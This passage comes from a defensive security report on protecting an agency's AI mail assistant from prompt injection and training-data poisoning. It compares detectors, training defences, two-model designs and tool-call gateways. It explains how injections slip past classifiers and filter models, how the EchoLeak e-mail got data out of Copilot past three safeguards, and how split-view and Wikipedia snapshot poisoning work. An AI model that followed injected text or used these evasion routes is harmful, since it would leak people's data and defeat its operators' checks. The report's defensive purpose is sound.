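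Prompt Guard 2 and PromptShield are trained classifiers, as is Microsoft's similarly named Prompt Shields. To build a classifier, a developer collects texts with and without injections, labels them, and trains a language model, often a small one, to give high scores to those with injections and low scores to the rest. In use, the software gives the classifier an e-mail, x, and gets back a score, s(x), between 0 and 1. It flags the e-mail if s(x) ≥ t, where t is a threshold. Some products return only the verdict, using a threshold the vendor chose.

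If the agency can choose the threshold, it might run the classifier over 20,000 past e-mails that staff have confirmed as harmless and sort them by score. For a false positive rate of 1%, it sets the threshold t to the 200th highest score. It then runs the classifier on a set of known injections to find the detection rate, the share it catches at that threshold. A much lower false positive rate requires a much larger sample, because at 0.01% the threshold would depend on only the two highest-scoring e-mails.

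Long documents are more likely to trigger false alarms. Many classifiers accept only a limited number of tokens, so the software divides a document into pieces and flags it if any piece reaches the threshold. If each piece of a harmless document has a 1% chance of a false alarm, independent of the others, a document of 20 pieces has a 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, chance of being wrongly flagged.

A classifier also depends on the examples it was trained on. Microsoft trained Prompt Shields on known injection techniques in several languages and keeps updating it for new ones, so a new technique may get through until an update covers it. The agency's mail is also hard to screen because letters from the public are full of instructions to staff, such as to correct an address or forward a form.

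A known-answer test, the method behind DataSentinel, checks how a text affects a model. The software generates a random string, such as "R7K2", and instructs a separate detection model to repeat it and ignore the text that follows. It then appends the incoming e-mail. The e-mail passes if the reply contains the string. Otherwise, an instruction in the e-mail has probably displaced the original one, and the software flags the e-mail. The detection model has no tools, so an injection that succeeds there causes no harm.

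This rule needs no numerical threshold, and it can catch an injection with unfamiliar wording if the injection works on the detection model. Developers can make the test more sensitive by fine-tuning the detection model to follow stray instructions more readily, but this risks more false alarms. An attacker can still evade the test with an injection that lets the detection model carry out its first instruction before following the injected one. The test can also miss an injection that works on the assistant's main model but not on the detection model.

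PromptArmor uses a second language model as a filter. The software prompts this model to check whether the e-mail contains instructions aimed at an AI system and, if so, to quote them exactly. If the model answers "yes", the software flags the e-mail. An operator who wants an adjustable threshold can use the probability that the model assigns to "yes". The software can then delete the quoted passage and pass on the rest, so the applicant still gets an answer about her permit. It should screen the remaining text again, because a deletion can join the words on either side into a new instruction.

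The agency needs no labelled examples for such a filter, and can describe the assistant's job in the prompt to help the model judge which instructions are out of place. But the filter is itself a language model reading untrusted text, so an attacker can write an injection that instructs the filter to answer "no". The filter also adds a model call for every text.

Microsoft researchers have developed a different kind of detector, TaskTracker, which uses the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing text. If the activations shift after the model reads an e-mail, it may have moved to a different task. The agency can access the activations because it runs an open-weight model on its own servers, but a customer of a hosted service usually can't.

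Microsoft's description of Prompt Shields gives no detection rate or false positive rate, so the product is hard for outsiders to judge. Published rates would be of limited help, because they would describe performance on the developer's test set. A detector that rarely flags encyclopaedia articles by mistake may often flag legitimate letters that ask an office to do something. The agency should test any detector on its own mail before relying on it.

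### Why most alerts are false

Suppose one document in 10,000 contains an injection, and a detector catches 95% of injections with a false positive rate of 1%. Among a million documents, 100 contain injections, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless documents, which is 9,999. Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts are real, or about one in 106.

The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. If π is the share of documents with injections, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

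P(injection | alert) = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π)).

When injections are rare, f(1 − π) is far larger than dπ, so the result depends mostly on the ratio of π to f. The table shows how the result changes with different detectors, still for a million documents, 100 of which contain injections.

| Detection rate | False positive rate | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
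| 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 1 in 106 |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1 in 101 |
| 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| 95% | 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 1 in 2 |
| 50% | 0.01% | 50 | 100 | 1 in 3 |

Perfect detection barely increases the share of alerts that are real, while cutting the false positive rate to a hundredth makes about half of them real. The detector in the last row misses half the attacks, yet its alerts are far more likely to be real than those in the first row. A vendor that advertises only a detection rate therefore omits the false positive rate, which is more important.

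Requiring two detectors to agree can lower the false positive rate. If both have the rates in the first row and their errors are independent, together they catch about 90% of injections and flag 0.01% of harmless documents, so nearly half the alerts are real. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, since a harmless letter asking staff to forward a file to a lawyer could easily set off both detectors.

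Whether one real alert in 106 is acceptable depends on what an alert triggers. At 10,000 e-mails a day, the agency would get about 101 alerts, one of them real on most days. If an analyst spent three minutes on each, the work would take five hours a day, and after a week of false alarms the analyst would probably start dismissing them unread. But if the software sends flagged e-mails to employees, who answer them without the assistant, the agency handles only about 1% of its mail the way it used to handle all of it, so it can tolerate the false alarms from a fairly sensitive detector.

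The detector would still miss one injection in 20. At one attack a day, an injection would reach the model about every three weeks, even if the attacker didn't study the detector and adapt. An attacker could also fill the queue with suspicious but harmless messages, hoping staff will release them in bulk.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could obtain internal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Word and Teams, by sending one e-mail. They called the flaw EchoLeak. The attack worked if Copilot retrieved the e-mail while answering one of the recipient's ordinary questions. The recipient didn't have to open the message or click on anything. According to Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, the attack could expose anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and the files it had retrieved.

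Reddy and Gujral describe three safeguards that failed:

- A classifier that Microsoft had deployed to detect injections in incoming content missed the e-mail, which read like an ordinary business request to its human recipient.
- A filter that removed external links from Copilot's answers recognised one way of writing a link but not another.
- A browser policy limited the sites from which Copilot's window could load content, but the approved sites included a Microsoft service that could pass a request on to an outside address.

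Only the classifier screened incoming text. It failed to distinguish a request to a person from an instruction to a model, the same distinction that makes the agency's mail difficult to screen. The link filter had a more familiar flaw, which was that its rule did not cover every format the next program accepted. Reddy and Gujral worked from published material, ran no experiments and had no access to Microsoft's filters, so their explanation of why the classifier failed is partly inference.

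The repair took about five months. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. Gruss considered this very long for such a repair and attributed it partly to the flaw's novelty. Microsoft completed the fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published its findings on 11 June, and Microsoft said no customers had been affected. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips embedded images and certain links from incoming external content, which is a check on the content's form.

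Reddy and Gujral also map each failure to SP 800-53 controls, and they place the missed e-mail under SI-10, SI-4 and SI-8 (the control on spam). But Microsoft had a check on incoming text, and an assessor might well have accepted it as implementing SI-10. The measures that Reddy and Gujral expect would have stopped the leak either restrict outgoing requests or require a person's approval. They did not test any of these measures.

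### The comparison with SQL injection

Gruss told Goldman that agents' basic flaw is processing trusted and untrusted data together, and compared it with the software vulnerabilities of the 1990s. Programmers have since found reliable fixes for some of those, including SQL injection. If prompt injection is the same kind of problem, better input validation might eventually fix it too.

The guidance on SI-3(8) in NIST's January 2026 outline likens parsing for system-level commands to identifying SQL injection attacks. NIST reasons that an organisation that understands how its machine-learning tools, model and data stores are connected can find and disable malicious code before it affects any of them. This makes sense for predictive AI, the outline's subject. A model that scores résumés does not follow instructions in them, so the danger is that a database or script behind the model will run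 a command in a résumé. Parsing suits those components because they follow fixed rules.

David C calls it dangerous to compare prompt injection with SQL injection. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because a database engine handles commands and data differently, but a language model does not. Detectors, special training and labels that mark text as data are all attempts to add this distinction. David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully cure prompt injection the way parameterised queries cured SQL injection.

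The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because NIST is discussing how to identify SQL injection attacks and David C how to prevent them. Parsing input for attacks was always the weaker defence, even for databases. It works tolerably well there because a SQL injection must end up as valid SQL, which has a small and exact grammar. A prompt injection can be any sentence, in any language, that influences the model, so a parser has no grammar to check it against. NIST's guidance would be misleading if NIST copied it unchanged into the overlays for generative AI and agents.

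The public vulnerability records also treat EchoLeak as a form of injection. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity 9.3 out of 10 and classes it as command injection. Microsoft's later entry in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* uses a broader class, the failure to neutralise "special elements" in output that another component uses. This class fits the links in Copilot's answer well, since they were markup that a browser interpreted, but it doesn't fit the e-mail, which was ordinary prose with no special elements to neutralise.

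David C suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but David C argues that a language model will always be open to the trick. Designers should therefore reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and reconsider using a language model if they cannot accept the remaining risk.

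Screening is useful even though the argument that no complete cure exists is convincing for current models. Checks on form remove whole classes of hidden text. Detectors stop many copied or careless attacks and force more capable attackers to experiment, which leaves traces. As David C points out, those traces can reveal an attack early, so the agency should log what it blocks, with the detector's score and version.

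Collab365's *Microsoft adds email prompt injection protection to Defender* describes a preview feature in Microsoft Defender that screens e-mails before delivery and isolates those with malicious instructions for AI systems. One such filter would protect every AI tool that reads the inbox, including any that an employee connects without telling the security team. Collab365 advises administrators to test the feature's coverage and false positives themselves.

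A text that passes screening may still be unsafe. RAND's statement that strict input validation "ensures" that systems detect and filter out harmful inputs makes it easy to assume otherwise, but it is too strong for prompt injection. David C advises buyers to beware of products that claim to stop prompt injection. Microsoft recommends that developers assume indirect injection is inevitable and design systems to contain it. A low detector score on an e-mail should therefore not give the agency's assistant any extra permission to open files or send messages.

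## Separating instructions from data and limiting what untrusted text can cause

An injection that gets past screening enters the same sequence of tokens as the system prompt. SI-10(6), the injection-prevention enhancement, sets a stricter standard than screening. NIST's example is the parameterised query, in which data cannot change the command. According to myctrl.tools' *SI-10(6) Injection Prevention*, the enhancement covers the inputs an organisation lists under SI-10, so the agency would have to meet the standard for e-mails, retrieved passages and tool-call results.

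Developers have tried two approaches. One is to mark untrusted text, or train the model to treat it as data, which makes the model less likely to follow injected instructions. The other is to assume the model will sometimes follow them, and build the surrounding software so that the attacker gains little when it does.

### Marking untrusted text

The simplest way to mark an e-mail is to enclose it in delimiters, such as tags, and state in the system prompt that everything between them is data. An attacker can forge the boundary by writing the closing delimiter inside the e-mail, followed by an instruction.

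The agency's software can delete copies of the delimiter from each e-mail, or generate a random delimiter that the sender cannot predict. But the model may still treat a near copy as the real delimiter, and it may also follow an injected instruction that does not imitate the delimiter.

Spotlighting, a group of techniques from Microsoft researchers, helps a model keep track of the boundary between instructions and data. One technique uses random delimiters. Another, datamarking, inserts a chosen character between words, so that "Please forward the file" becomes "Please^forward^the^file". The system prompt tells the model never to follow instructions written that way. Even a sentence in the middle of a long e-mail is marked. A third technique encodes the whole e-mail, for example in base64, so that an injected instruction looks nothing like the instructions in the system prompt. The model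 has to decode the e-mail to answer it, and a less capable model may misread the applicant's question.

Spotlighting needs no retraining and takes little work to add, but some injections still succeed. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) used it as a baseline on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in the data an agent reads. Two injections succeeded despite the marking.

*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework that puts tags around every input, adds hashes to show where each came from, and places security instructions in the context. The paper's comparison of the framework to HTTPS, the protocol that protects web traffic, is too generous. A browser can refuse a connection when a cryptographic check fails, but a model can process a tag and an instruction to respect it and still do what the attacker wrote. The hashes also do not help with the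 permit e-mail, because it is an authentic message from its sender. The strongest part of the framework is its "behavior certificate", a list of the tools and files an agent may use, because ordinary code enforces the list outside the model.

### Training a model to favour trusted instructions

OpenAI researchers proposed the instruction hierarchy, which ranks the system prompt first, the user's message second and the results of tool calls third. Developers train the model on examples in which text at different ranks agrees or conflicts. If a user asks for an answer in Spanish and the system prompt does not forbid it, the target reply is in Spanish. If lower-ranked text contradicts the system prompt, the target reply is the one the model would have given without that text. Neelou and colleagues point out that the method requires retraining and a large amount of security training data.

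StruQ, short for "structured queries", combines a fixed format with training. Software places the trusted instruction and the untrusted data in separate fields, divided by reserved tokens, and deletes any copies of those tokens from the data. The developers then fine-tune the model on examples in which some data fields contain an injected instruction. The target reply always answers the instruction in the trusted field, so the model learns to follow or ignore an instruction based on its position.

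SecAlign keeps this format but trains on pairs of replies. Its developers take an input x, made up of an instruction and its data, and insert a second instruction into the data. The preferred reply, y⁺, answers the genuine instruction. The rejected reply, y⁻, answers the inserted one. Software can build these examples from an existing collection of instructions and replies, so nobody has to compare the replies by hand. Training adjusts the parameters θ to minimise

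L(θ) = −E[ log σ( β log (π_θ(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β log (π_θ(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)) ) ].

The symbols have these meanings:

- π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model gives the reply y to the input x, which is the product of the probabilities of the reply's tokens.
- π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage of training.
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and log is the natural logarithm.
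- β is a positive constant that the developer chooses. With a smaller β, the model has to move further from the reference model to achieve the same reduction in loss.
- E is the average over the training examples.

When training starts, the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss is −log σ(0), or about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the preferred reply ten times as probable as before and the rejected reply a thousandth as probable, the number inside σ becomes 0.1 × log 10,000, or about 0.92, and the loss falls to about 0.34. Unlike StruQ's training, which only raises the probability of the correct reply, this objective also directly penalises the reply the attacker wants. However, the loss depends only on the difference between the logarithms of the two ratios, so training can reduce it by making the attacker's reply less probable without making the correct one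 more probable.

Neelou and colleagues say SecAlign adds no delay and no extra tokens when the model is in use. They also say that its training needs expensive computing resources, that developers have to repeat it as new attacks appear, and that engineers who use someone else's hosted model cannot apply it. They are promoting a framework that avoids retraining, so they have an interest in stressing these drawbacks. The agency runs an open-weight model on its own servers, so it could do this training itself. It should do so after fine-tuning the model on its archive of letters and staff answers, because that fine-tuning could weaken the effect of earlier SecAlign training.

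A newer method, defensive tokens, partly avoids this drawback. Its developers train a few special inputs to place in the context, and an operator can add them to only the prompts that need protection. Neelou and colleagues object that the method gives the operator no control over which actions the model may take.

All of these methods reduce the chance that an injection succeeds but do not eliminate it. If training cut that chance from 20% to 1%, an attacker would need 100 attempts on average instead of five, and a script can send 100 e-mails in minutes. A parameterised query has no comparable failure rate, so neither marking nor training meets the standard in SI-10(6).

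### Fixing the plan before the model reads untrusted text

Developers can build an agent from two models so that, as in a parameterised query, the command is set before the untrusted text is added. A privileged model receives the employee's request and a description of the tools, but no untrusted text, and writes a plan with named variables in place of the data. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but cannot call any tools. Software puts the quarantined model's output into the variables and carries out the plan without passing their contents to the privileged model.

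CaMeL, from researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, develops this idea furthest. The privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments' labels against a policy that the engineers wrote. Even if the quarantined model follows an injected instruction, it can only change the contents of a variable.

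The interpreter also has to label values that it computes from other values. If it computes v from v₁, …, vₙ, two rules apply. It treats v as trusted only if all of v₁, …, vₙ are trusted. And if R(v) is the set of people who may read v, then

R(v) = R(v₁) ∩ … ∩ R(vₙ),

so only someone entitled to read every ingredient may read the result. Suppose Ms Adams writes to the agency, and a draft reply combines her letter, which she and the staff may read, with the file of Mr Brown, which he and the staff may read. Only the staff are in both sets. The interpreter will show the draft to an employee but will not send it to Ms Adams, Mr Brown or anyone else outside the agency.

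Information can also escape through a program's choices. If a program sends Ms Adams a standard letter only when Mr Brown's application has failed, the letter reveals the result even though it contains nothing from his file. The interpreter can prevent this by applying the file's labels to everything the program does depending on the result, but it will then block more legitimate actions.

FIDES, from Microsoft researchers, uses similar labels but lets the agent choose each step as it works, so it suits tasks whose steps nobody can list in advance. The software stores the result of each tool call in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can retrieve the contents, but if they are untrusted, its whole context becomes untrusted, and the policy can then block consequential calls such as "send". The agent can often avoid this by having a quarantined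 model answer a narrow question about the variable, such as whether a letter concerns a building permit. If the planning model instead reads untrusted contents directly, the agent may be unable to finish its task.

Neelou and colleagues call designs that isolate models in this way theoretically robust but impractical for many deployments, because they add delay, use more tokens, and require developers to restructure the application. They make a similar complaint about f-secure, in which the model writes a structured plan for inspection before anything runs, because the delay grows with the depth of the plan. Delay matters less to the agency than to a chatbot operator, because an applicant who writes about a permit does not expect an answer within seconds. The restructuring does add work, since engineers must write a policy for every tool and keep it up to date.

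These designs also assume that someone trusted has made a request. When the assistant processes the inbox automatically, the only request is in the e-mail, which is untrusted. The engineers can solve this by writing a few plans in advance, such as one for questions about an application's progress, one for form requests and one for changes of address. The quarantined model assigns each e-mail to one of these plans or to a queue for staff. An attacker can influence the assignment but cannot add a plan.

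### One malicious e-mail, step by step

Suppose an employee selects the permit e-mail and types, "Answer this using the applicant's file." The e-mail contains a hidden instruction to find Mr Brown's case file and send it to an outside address. A system similar to CaMeL would handle the request as follows.

| Step | What the software does | What the injected text could change | The check |
|---|---|---|---|
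| 1. Plan | The privileged model writes the remaining steps from the employee's request | Nothing, because this model has not read the e-mail | The plan may use only permitted tools |
| 2. Fetch | Code retrieves the e-mail and labels it untrusted | Nothing | The employee must have access to this inbox |
| 3. Extract | The quarantined model fills in a case number and chooses a question type from a list | Either field | Both fields must have the right format |
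| 4. Open the file | Code looks up the case number | Which file the software requests | The sender must be a party to the case |
| 5. Draft | The quarantined model writes a reply from the question and the file | The wording of the reply | None on whether the reply is true |
| 6. Send | Code takes the recipient's address from the case record and sends the reply | Nothing about the address | The recipient must be entitled to read everything used in the draft |

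The attacker's instruction, as written, fails because the plan has no step that sends anything to an address from the e-mail. The quarantined model could output "send Mr Brown's file", but no code would interpret those words as a tool call.

An attacker who knows the design would instead target step 3 with an injection that makes the quarantined model return Mr Brown's case number. The number has the right format, so it passes. Step 4 then refuses the action because the sender is not a party to Mr Brown's case. The software puts the e-mail in the staff queue with the reason for the refusal.

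The attacker could get past step 4 by forging Mr Brown's address as the sender, since an e-mail's sender line is easy to fake. But step 6 would then send the reply to the address in the case record, which is Mr Brown's own. The unexpected letter would be a nuisance to him, but no information would leak to the attacker.

Step 6 applies the trusted-source rule in SI-10(5) to a single field of a tool call, where the agency can be far stricter than with whole e-mails. The recipient's address must come from the case database, never from a letter. *SI-10 Information Input Validation* lists AC-3 (access enforcement) and AC-6 (least privilege) as related to SI-10(5). The connection is close here because the source of the address determines who receives the file.

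The design does not stop an injection from influencing what the reply says, because a second language model interprets the untrusted text to write the draft. Text inserted into a SQL placeholder, by contrast, stays inert. The damage is small when the reply goes only to the attacker, but much greater in two other cases. If the employee asks for a summary, the injected text can make the model falsely report that an applicant has withdrawn an objection, and the employee may act on it. If an attacker gets a document with a false account number for permit fees into the retrieval store, the assistant may pass the number on to honest applicants. The policy allows every tool call in both cases.

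Labels can reduce this risk where the agency knows which facts matter. The software could fill in fees, deadlines and account numbers from a trusted table instead of letting the model write them, and it could show an employee which sentences of a summary depend on untrusted text. It has no comparable way to check whether an ordinary sentence is true.

The design also blocks some legitimate requests. If Ms Adams hires a lawyer who is not yet in the case record, step 4 will block the lawyer's written request for the file until a member of staff verifies the lawyer. An employee who types "Do whatever this letter asks" will get no useful plan, because the privileged model cannot plan from a letter it has not read. The agency should accept that second limitation, because carrying out the request would in effect give the letter's sender the employee's authority.

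### Checking authority at the tool call

An agency that cannot rebuild its assistant around two models can still put a check between the existing model and its tools, starting with least privilege (AC-6). In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends giving every agent its own identity. An agent that sorts support tickets for a whole business would act under its own identity, with permission to read the queue and to change only routing and labels. An agent working for one person would also attach that person's identity to each request, and could do only what both it and the person are permitted to do. If it used the person's login instead, nobody could tell from the logs which of them had acted, and an attacker whose injection succeeded could reach everything the person can.

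Thakker separates permission to propose a change from permission to apply it. For the mail assistant, the equivalent is separating drafting from sending. He also prefers a proxy that adds passwords and keys to a request after it leaves the agent, so an injection cannot make the agent reveal them. But a hijacked agent can still misuse its legitimate access, and a proxy that adds credentials to every request will help it do so. The proxy therefore needs its own list of permitted destinations.

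Permissions of this kind describe everything an employee's assistant may ever do, which is usually far more than one request needs. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, use the request itself to narrow them. Their gateway derives a short-lived certificate from the user's authenticated message. The certificate lists the kinds of action that the message justifies, the records involved and the limits on any effect. The gateway hides all other tools from the model and checks each proposed call against the certificate. Zhu and Wang write the basic rule as

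P_session(u) ⪯ P_static(a),

where u is the user's request, a is the application through which the agent connects, and ⪯ means "no more permissive than". A request can reduce the agent's standing permissions but never add to them.

Attachments, retrieved text and tool results do not count as part of the request. In one of Zhu and Wang's examples, a user asks for a summary of an attachment that contains an instruction to export all records. The certificate permits summarising but not exporting, so the gateway hides the export tool or denies the call, even if the model tries to follow the instruction.

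The rule above always holds if the gateway works correctly and every call passes through it. Keeping the agent within what the user asked for is harder, because software (possibly a language model) has to translate the request into a certificate and may make the certificate too broad. Zhu and Wang's results reflect this difference. In a deterministic comparison that used reference certificates, a combined indicator of unsafe exposure fell from 1 to 0. In end-to-end trials with real models, their combined system completed no unsafe actions, but it accepted between 9% and 27% of unsafe authority as drafts that it did not carry out. A stricter procedure removed those drafts but substantially reduced the amount of work completed. The trials used synthetic tasks and a smaller set adapted from outside benchmarks, so the agency's results on its own mail will probably differ.

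Kodathala's gateway, aiAuthZ, focuses on verifying who made a request. Each user's message carries a code computed from the message and a secret key, together with a timestamp and a number that the gateway accepts only once. By default, the gateway rejects a message if its timestamp is more than 300 seconds off. A claim in an e-mail that a manager has approved an action has no effect because it has no valid code. The gateway then applies rules on roles, file paths, web addresses and recipients. It runs on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials, so a hijacked agent cannot rewrite the rules.

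Kodathala tested 15 models against eight attack scenarios. The models he tested in full refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks, and the most expensive model refused only half. With the gateway, no attack succeeded against any of the 15 models, and the gateway took at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the gateway blocked all seven tool calls that served the attacker, but it also blocked one legitimate payment to a new recipient.

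These results are encouraging, but the evaluation was small and the gateway's own developer ran it. If the seven calls were a random sample of attacks, a gateway that stopped only 65% of attacks would still stop all seven about one time in 20. The eight scenarios came from a published collection of agent failures that Kodathala also used to motivate the design, so they are weak evidence of how the gateway would handle attacks he did not anticipate. The blocked payment resembles the case of Ms Adams's new lawyer, and the agency should expect many such cases because it constantly deals with people it has not written to before.

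Kodathala describes three limits of the gateway. It proves which employee made a request, but if that employee asks the assistant to read an e-mail containing an injection, the injection acts with the employee's authority, and only the rules on arguments and call rates limit the damage. A series of calls can also cause harm even when the rules permit each one. Finally, in tests with two agent programs that kept their built-in tools, the model used those tools for the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway. An agency that adds a gateway therefore has to remove every other route to the same files and mail server.

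Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, recommend a similar check in guidance summarised in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*. They consider default-deny at the tool call the most important design pattern for securing agents. Under default-deny, the software refuses any call that no rule permits. They also advise against letting one agent combine access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with outsiders. The mail assistant has all three. The agency cannot remove any of them without ending the service, but it can divide them between components. In the two-model design, for example, the quarantined model can read letters but cannot send anything.

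Rittenhouse and Johnson also propose that, before any text enters the context, the system limit retrieval to what the user could open in the ordinary application. This helps even when every later check fails, because an injection cannot make a model disclose a file the model never received.

### Asking a person

Human approval seems the natural safeguard for an action that no rule can settle. Rittenhouse and Johnson send every high-impact action to a person, however confident the software is, and let low-impact actions run unattended when confidence is high. Human approval becomes difficult at high volume. Approving 10,000 replies a day at 30 seconds each would take an employee 83 hours. If rules settled 98% of the replies and staff reviewed the other 200, the work would take less than two hours.

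People also review each action less carefully when they have to approve too many. In an August 2026 post on agents and identity, NIST listed overuse of human approval among the poor practices that would bring back old vulnerabilities, alongside shared credentials and overly broad access, according to Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI*. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese article on the same post, reports that NIST compares these approvals to login prompts on phones, which people start to accept by reflex when they see too many. NIST points instead to work on a "flight plan", a set of actions that a person approves in advance and the agent may not go beyond. This resembles the fixed plans in CaMeL, with a person approving the plan once instead of each step.

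An attacker can exploit approval by generating plausible drafts to exhaust the reviewers. Zhu and Wang include this attacker in their threat model, and for that reason they count an accepted draft as a grant of authority. The agency can limit the number of drafts from one sender. It should also build the approval screen from the tool call itself, showing the recipient, the files and the exact message. If the model instead writes the description that the employee approves, an injection can make it describe the disclosure of a case file as a routine acknowledgement.

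### NIST's tenets for agent identity

NIST's guidance has moved towards controls outside the model. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found that respondents to NIST's request for advice on securing agents repeatedly asked for an agent overlay, a deterministic layer that enforces policy, and agent identities. On 27 October 2026, NIST published ten tenets in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a blog post from its project on agent identity and authorisation. The project's earlier concept paper had drawn more than 600 responses.

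Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the principles. Each agent should have its own identity, separate from those of the people it works for and traceable to whoever started it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should become involved as the stakes rise. The organisation should keep what an agent is allowed to do separate from what it decides to try, and should record its actions in a log that the agent cannot alter.

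NIST states in the tenets that "guardrails alone are insufficient". To address the confused deputy problem, which underlies prompt injection, it combines delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic access decisions. In the agency's case, delegation means that each tool call identifies the employee who made the request, and least privilege limits the call to that employee's cases. Separate policy keeps the rules outside the model's context, so an e-mail can't alter them. Deterministic decisions give the same answer to the same call, whatever wording led the model to propose it.

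The tenets are design goals, and NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet all of them. It plans demonstrations and a practice guide with example implementations. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports conference remarks by Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme and co-wrote the tenets. He said that the project is looking at giving agents credentials only when they need them, and that policies must avoid exhausting people with consent requests.

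The project may not cover the whole assistant, which combines tool use with retrieval-augmented generation. The project's concept paper covered agents that use tools to take actions but left retrieval-augmented generation out of scope, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards*. The tenets apply to the assistant's search and send calls but do little about a false account number in the document store, which the assistant can repeat to an applicant without exceeding anyone's authority. The agency's main protection against this is its own entry under SI-10(5), which allows only named staff to add files.

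## Checking training data before it is used

Fixed plans and permission checks limit what an injected e-mail can make the agency's assistant do, but they apply only after training, so they cannot prevent poisoned text from affecting the model's parameters. Both the web text used to train the downloaded model and the agency's own fine-tuning records could be poisoned, so the publisher and the agency each need to check their data before training.

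A matching digest proves only that a record has not changed since someone computed the digest. A letter that an attacker wrote in 2021 to poison the training data will pass every such check under SI-7, so someone still has to judge each record's contents before approving it.

### Web data that change after listing

Many publishers of web datasets distribute lists of addresses instead of the content because of storage costs, privacy or copyright. An attacker can buy a lapsed domain on such a list and serve new content to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this attack split-view poisoning.

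Researchers studied ten datasets, mostly of images with captions. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six lapsed domains from each and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, and training a model on the result. The attack succeeded 60% of the time in making the model misclassify a chosen image. They also searched two datasets for signs that someone had carried out such an attack and found none.

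The dataset's maintainer can guard against this by publishing a digest of each item along with its address. If xᵢ is the content when the maintainer lists it and H is the hash function, the maintainer publishes hᵢ = H(xᵢ). A user who later receives x′ᵢ keeps it only if H(x′ᵢ) = hᵢ. This works only if the user's software makes the comparison. Two older face datasets already came with digests, but for each dataset, only one of the six most popular download scripts checked them. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets began to include digests, and the researchers added a check to the most widely used download tool.

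Strict checking rejects images that have changed for harmless reasons. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. Resizing or re-encoding a picture changes its digest completely, so a strict check would discard 62% of the images that were still available. A perceptual hash, which gives similar pictures similar values, would keep more of them. But it offers little protection, because an attacker can craft a poisoned image to match the original's perceptual hash.

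Digests also do not help when the content is already malicious when the maintainer records it. Wikipedia's volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but many language datasets use snapshots of the site, which Wikipedia takes on a published schedule and in a predictable order. An attacker can edit an article shortly before the snapshot reaches it. The snapshot then preserves the malicious edit, with a valid digest, even if a volunteer reverts the article an hour later. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, although they expect bans and limits on editing to keep the real figure lower.

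Waiting is a better defence here. About half of the reversions on English Wikipedia happen within five minutes and 90% within a day. If Wikipedia held each snapshot for a day and applied trusted moderators' corrections before releasing it, a fifth as much vandalism would remain. The agency can do the same by keeping each letter out of its training set until some months after the case has closed, so that staff have time to discover any fraud.

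### Provenance records and signed manifests

A digest is more useful alongside a record of where the data came from. For each letter, the agency might record the sender's address, the date of arrival, the case, the employee who answered and the engineer who approved the letter for training. The engineers can put these entries and the digests in a file, called a manifest, and sign it. Before training, software checks the signature, recomputes every digest and compares the files it finds with the manifest, so it can detect added and missing letters as well as altered ones.

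If the agency later learns that one of its correspondents was an attacker, the manifests will show which records came from that person and which models the engineers trained on them. But the signature only proves who approved the manifest, so an entry may still be wrong, for example because the sender forged the address. The agency also can't write such a manifest for the web text used to train its downloaded model. It depends on the publisher for that information, and many publishers disclose little about their training data.

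US security agencies and foreign partners recommended much the same measures in joint guidance on AI data security in May 2025: tracking where data came from, verifying it with hashes and signing trusted revisions. SP 800-53's provenance control, SR-4, covers data associated with a system as well as its components. NIST proposes to include SR-4 in its overlay for predictive AI, but the January 2026 outline lists it by name only. Until NIST adds detail, SP 800-218A, on secure development, is the more relevant guide for developers.

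### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

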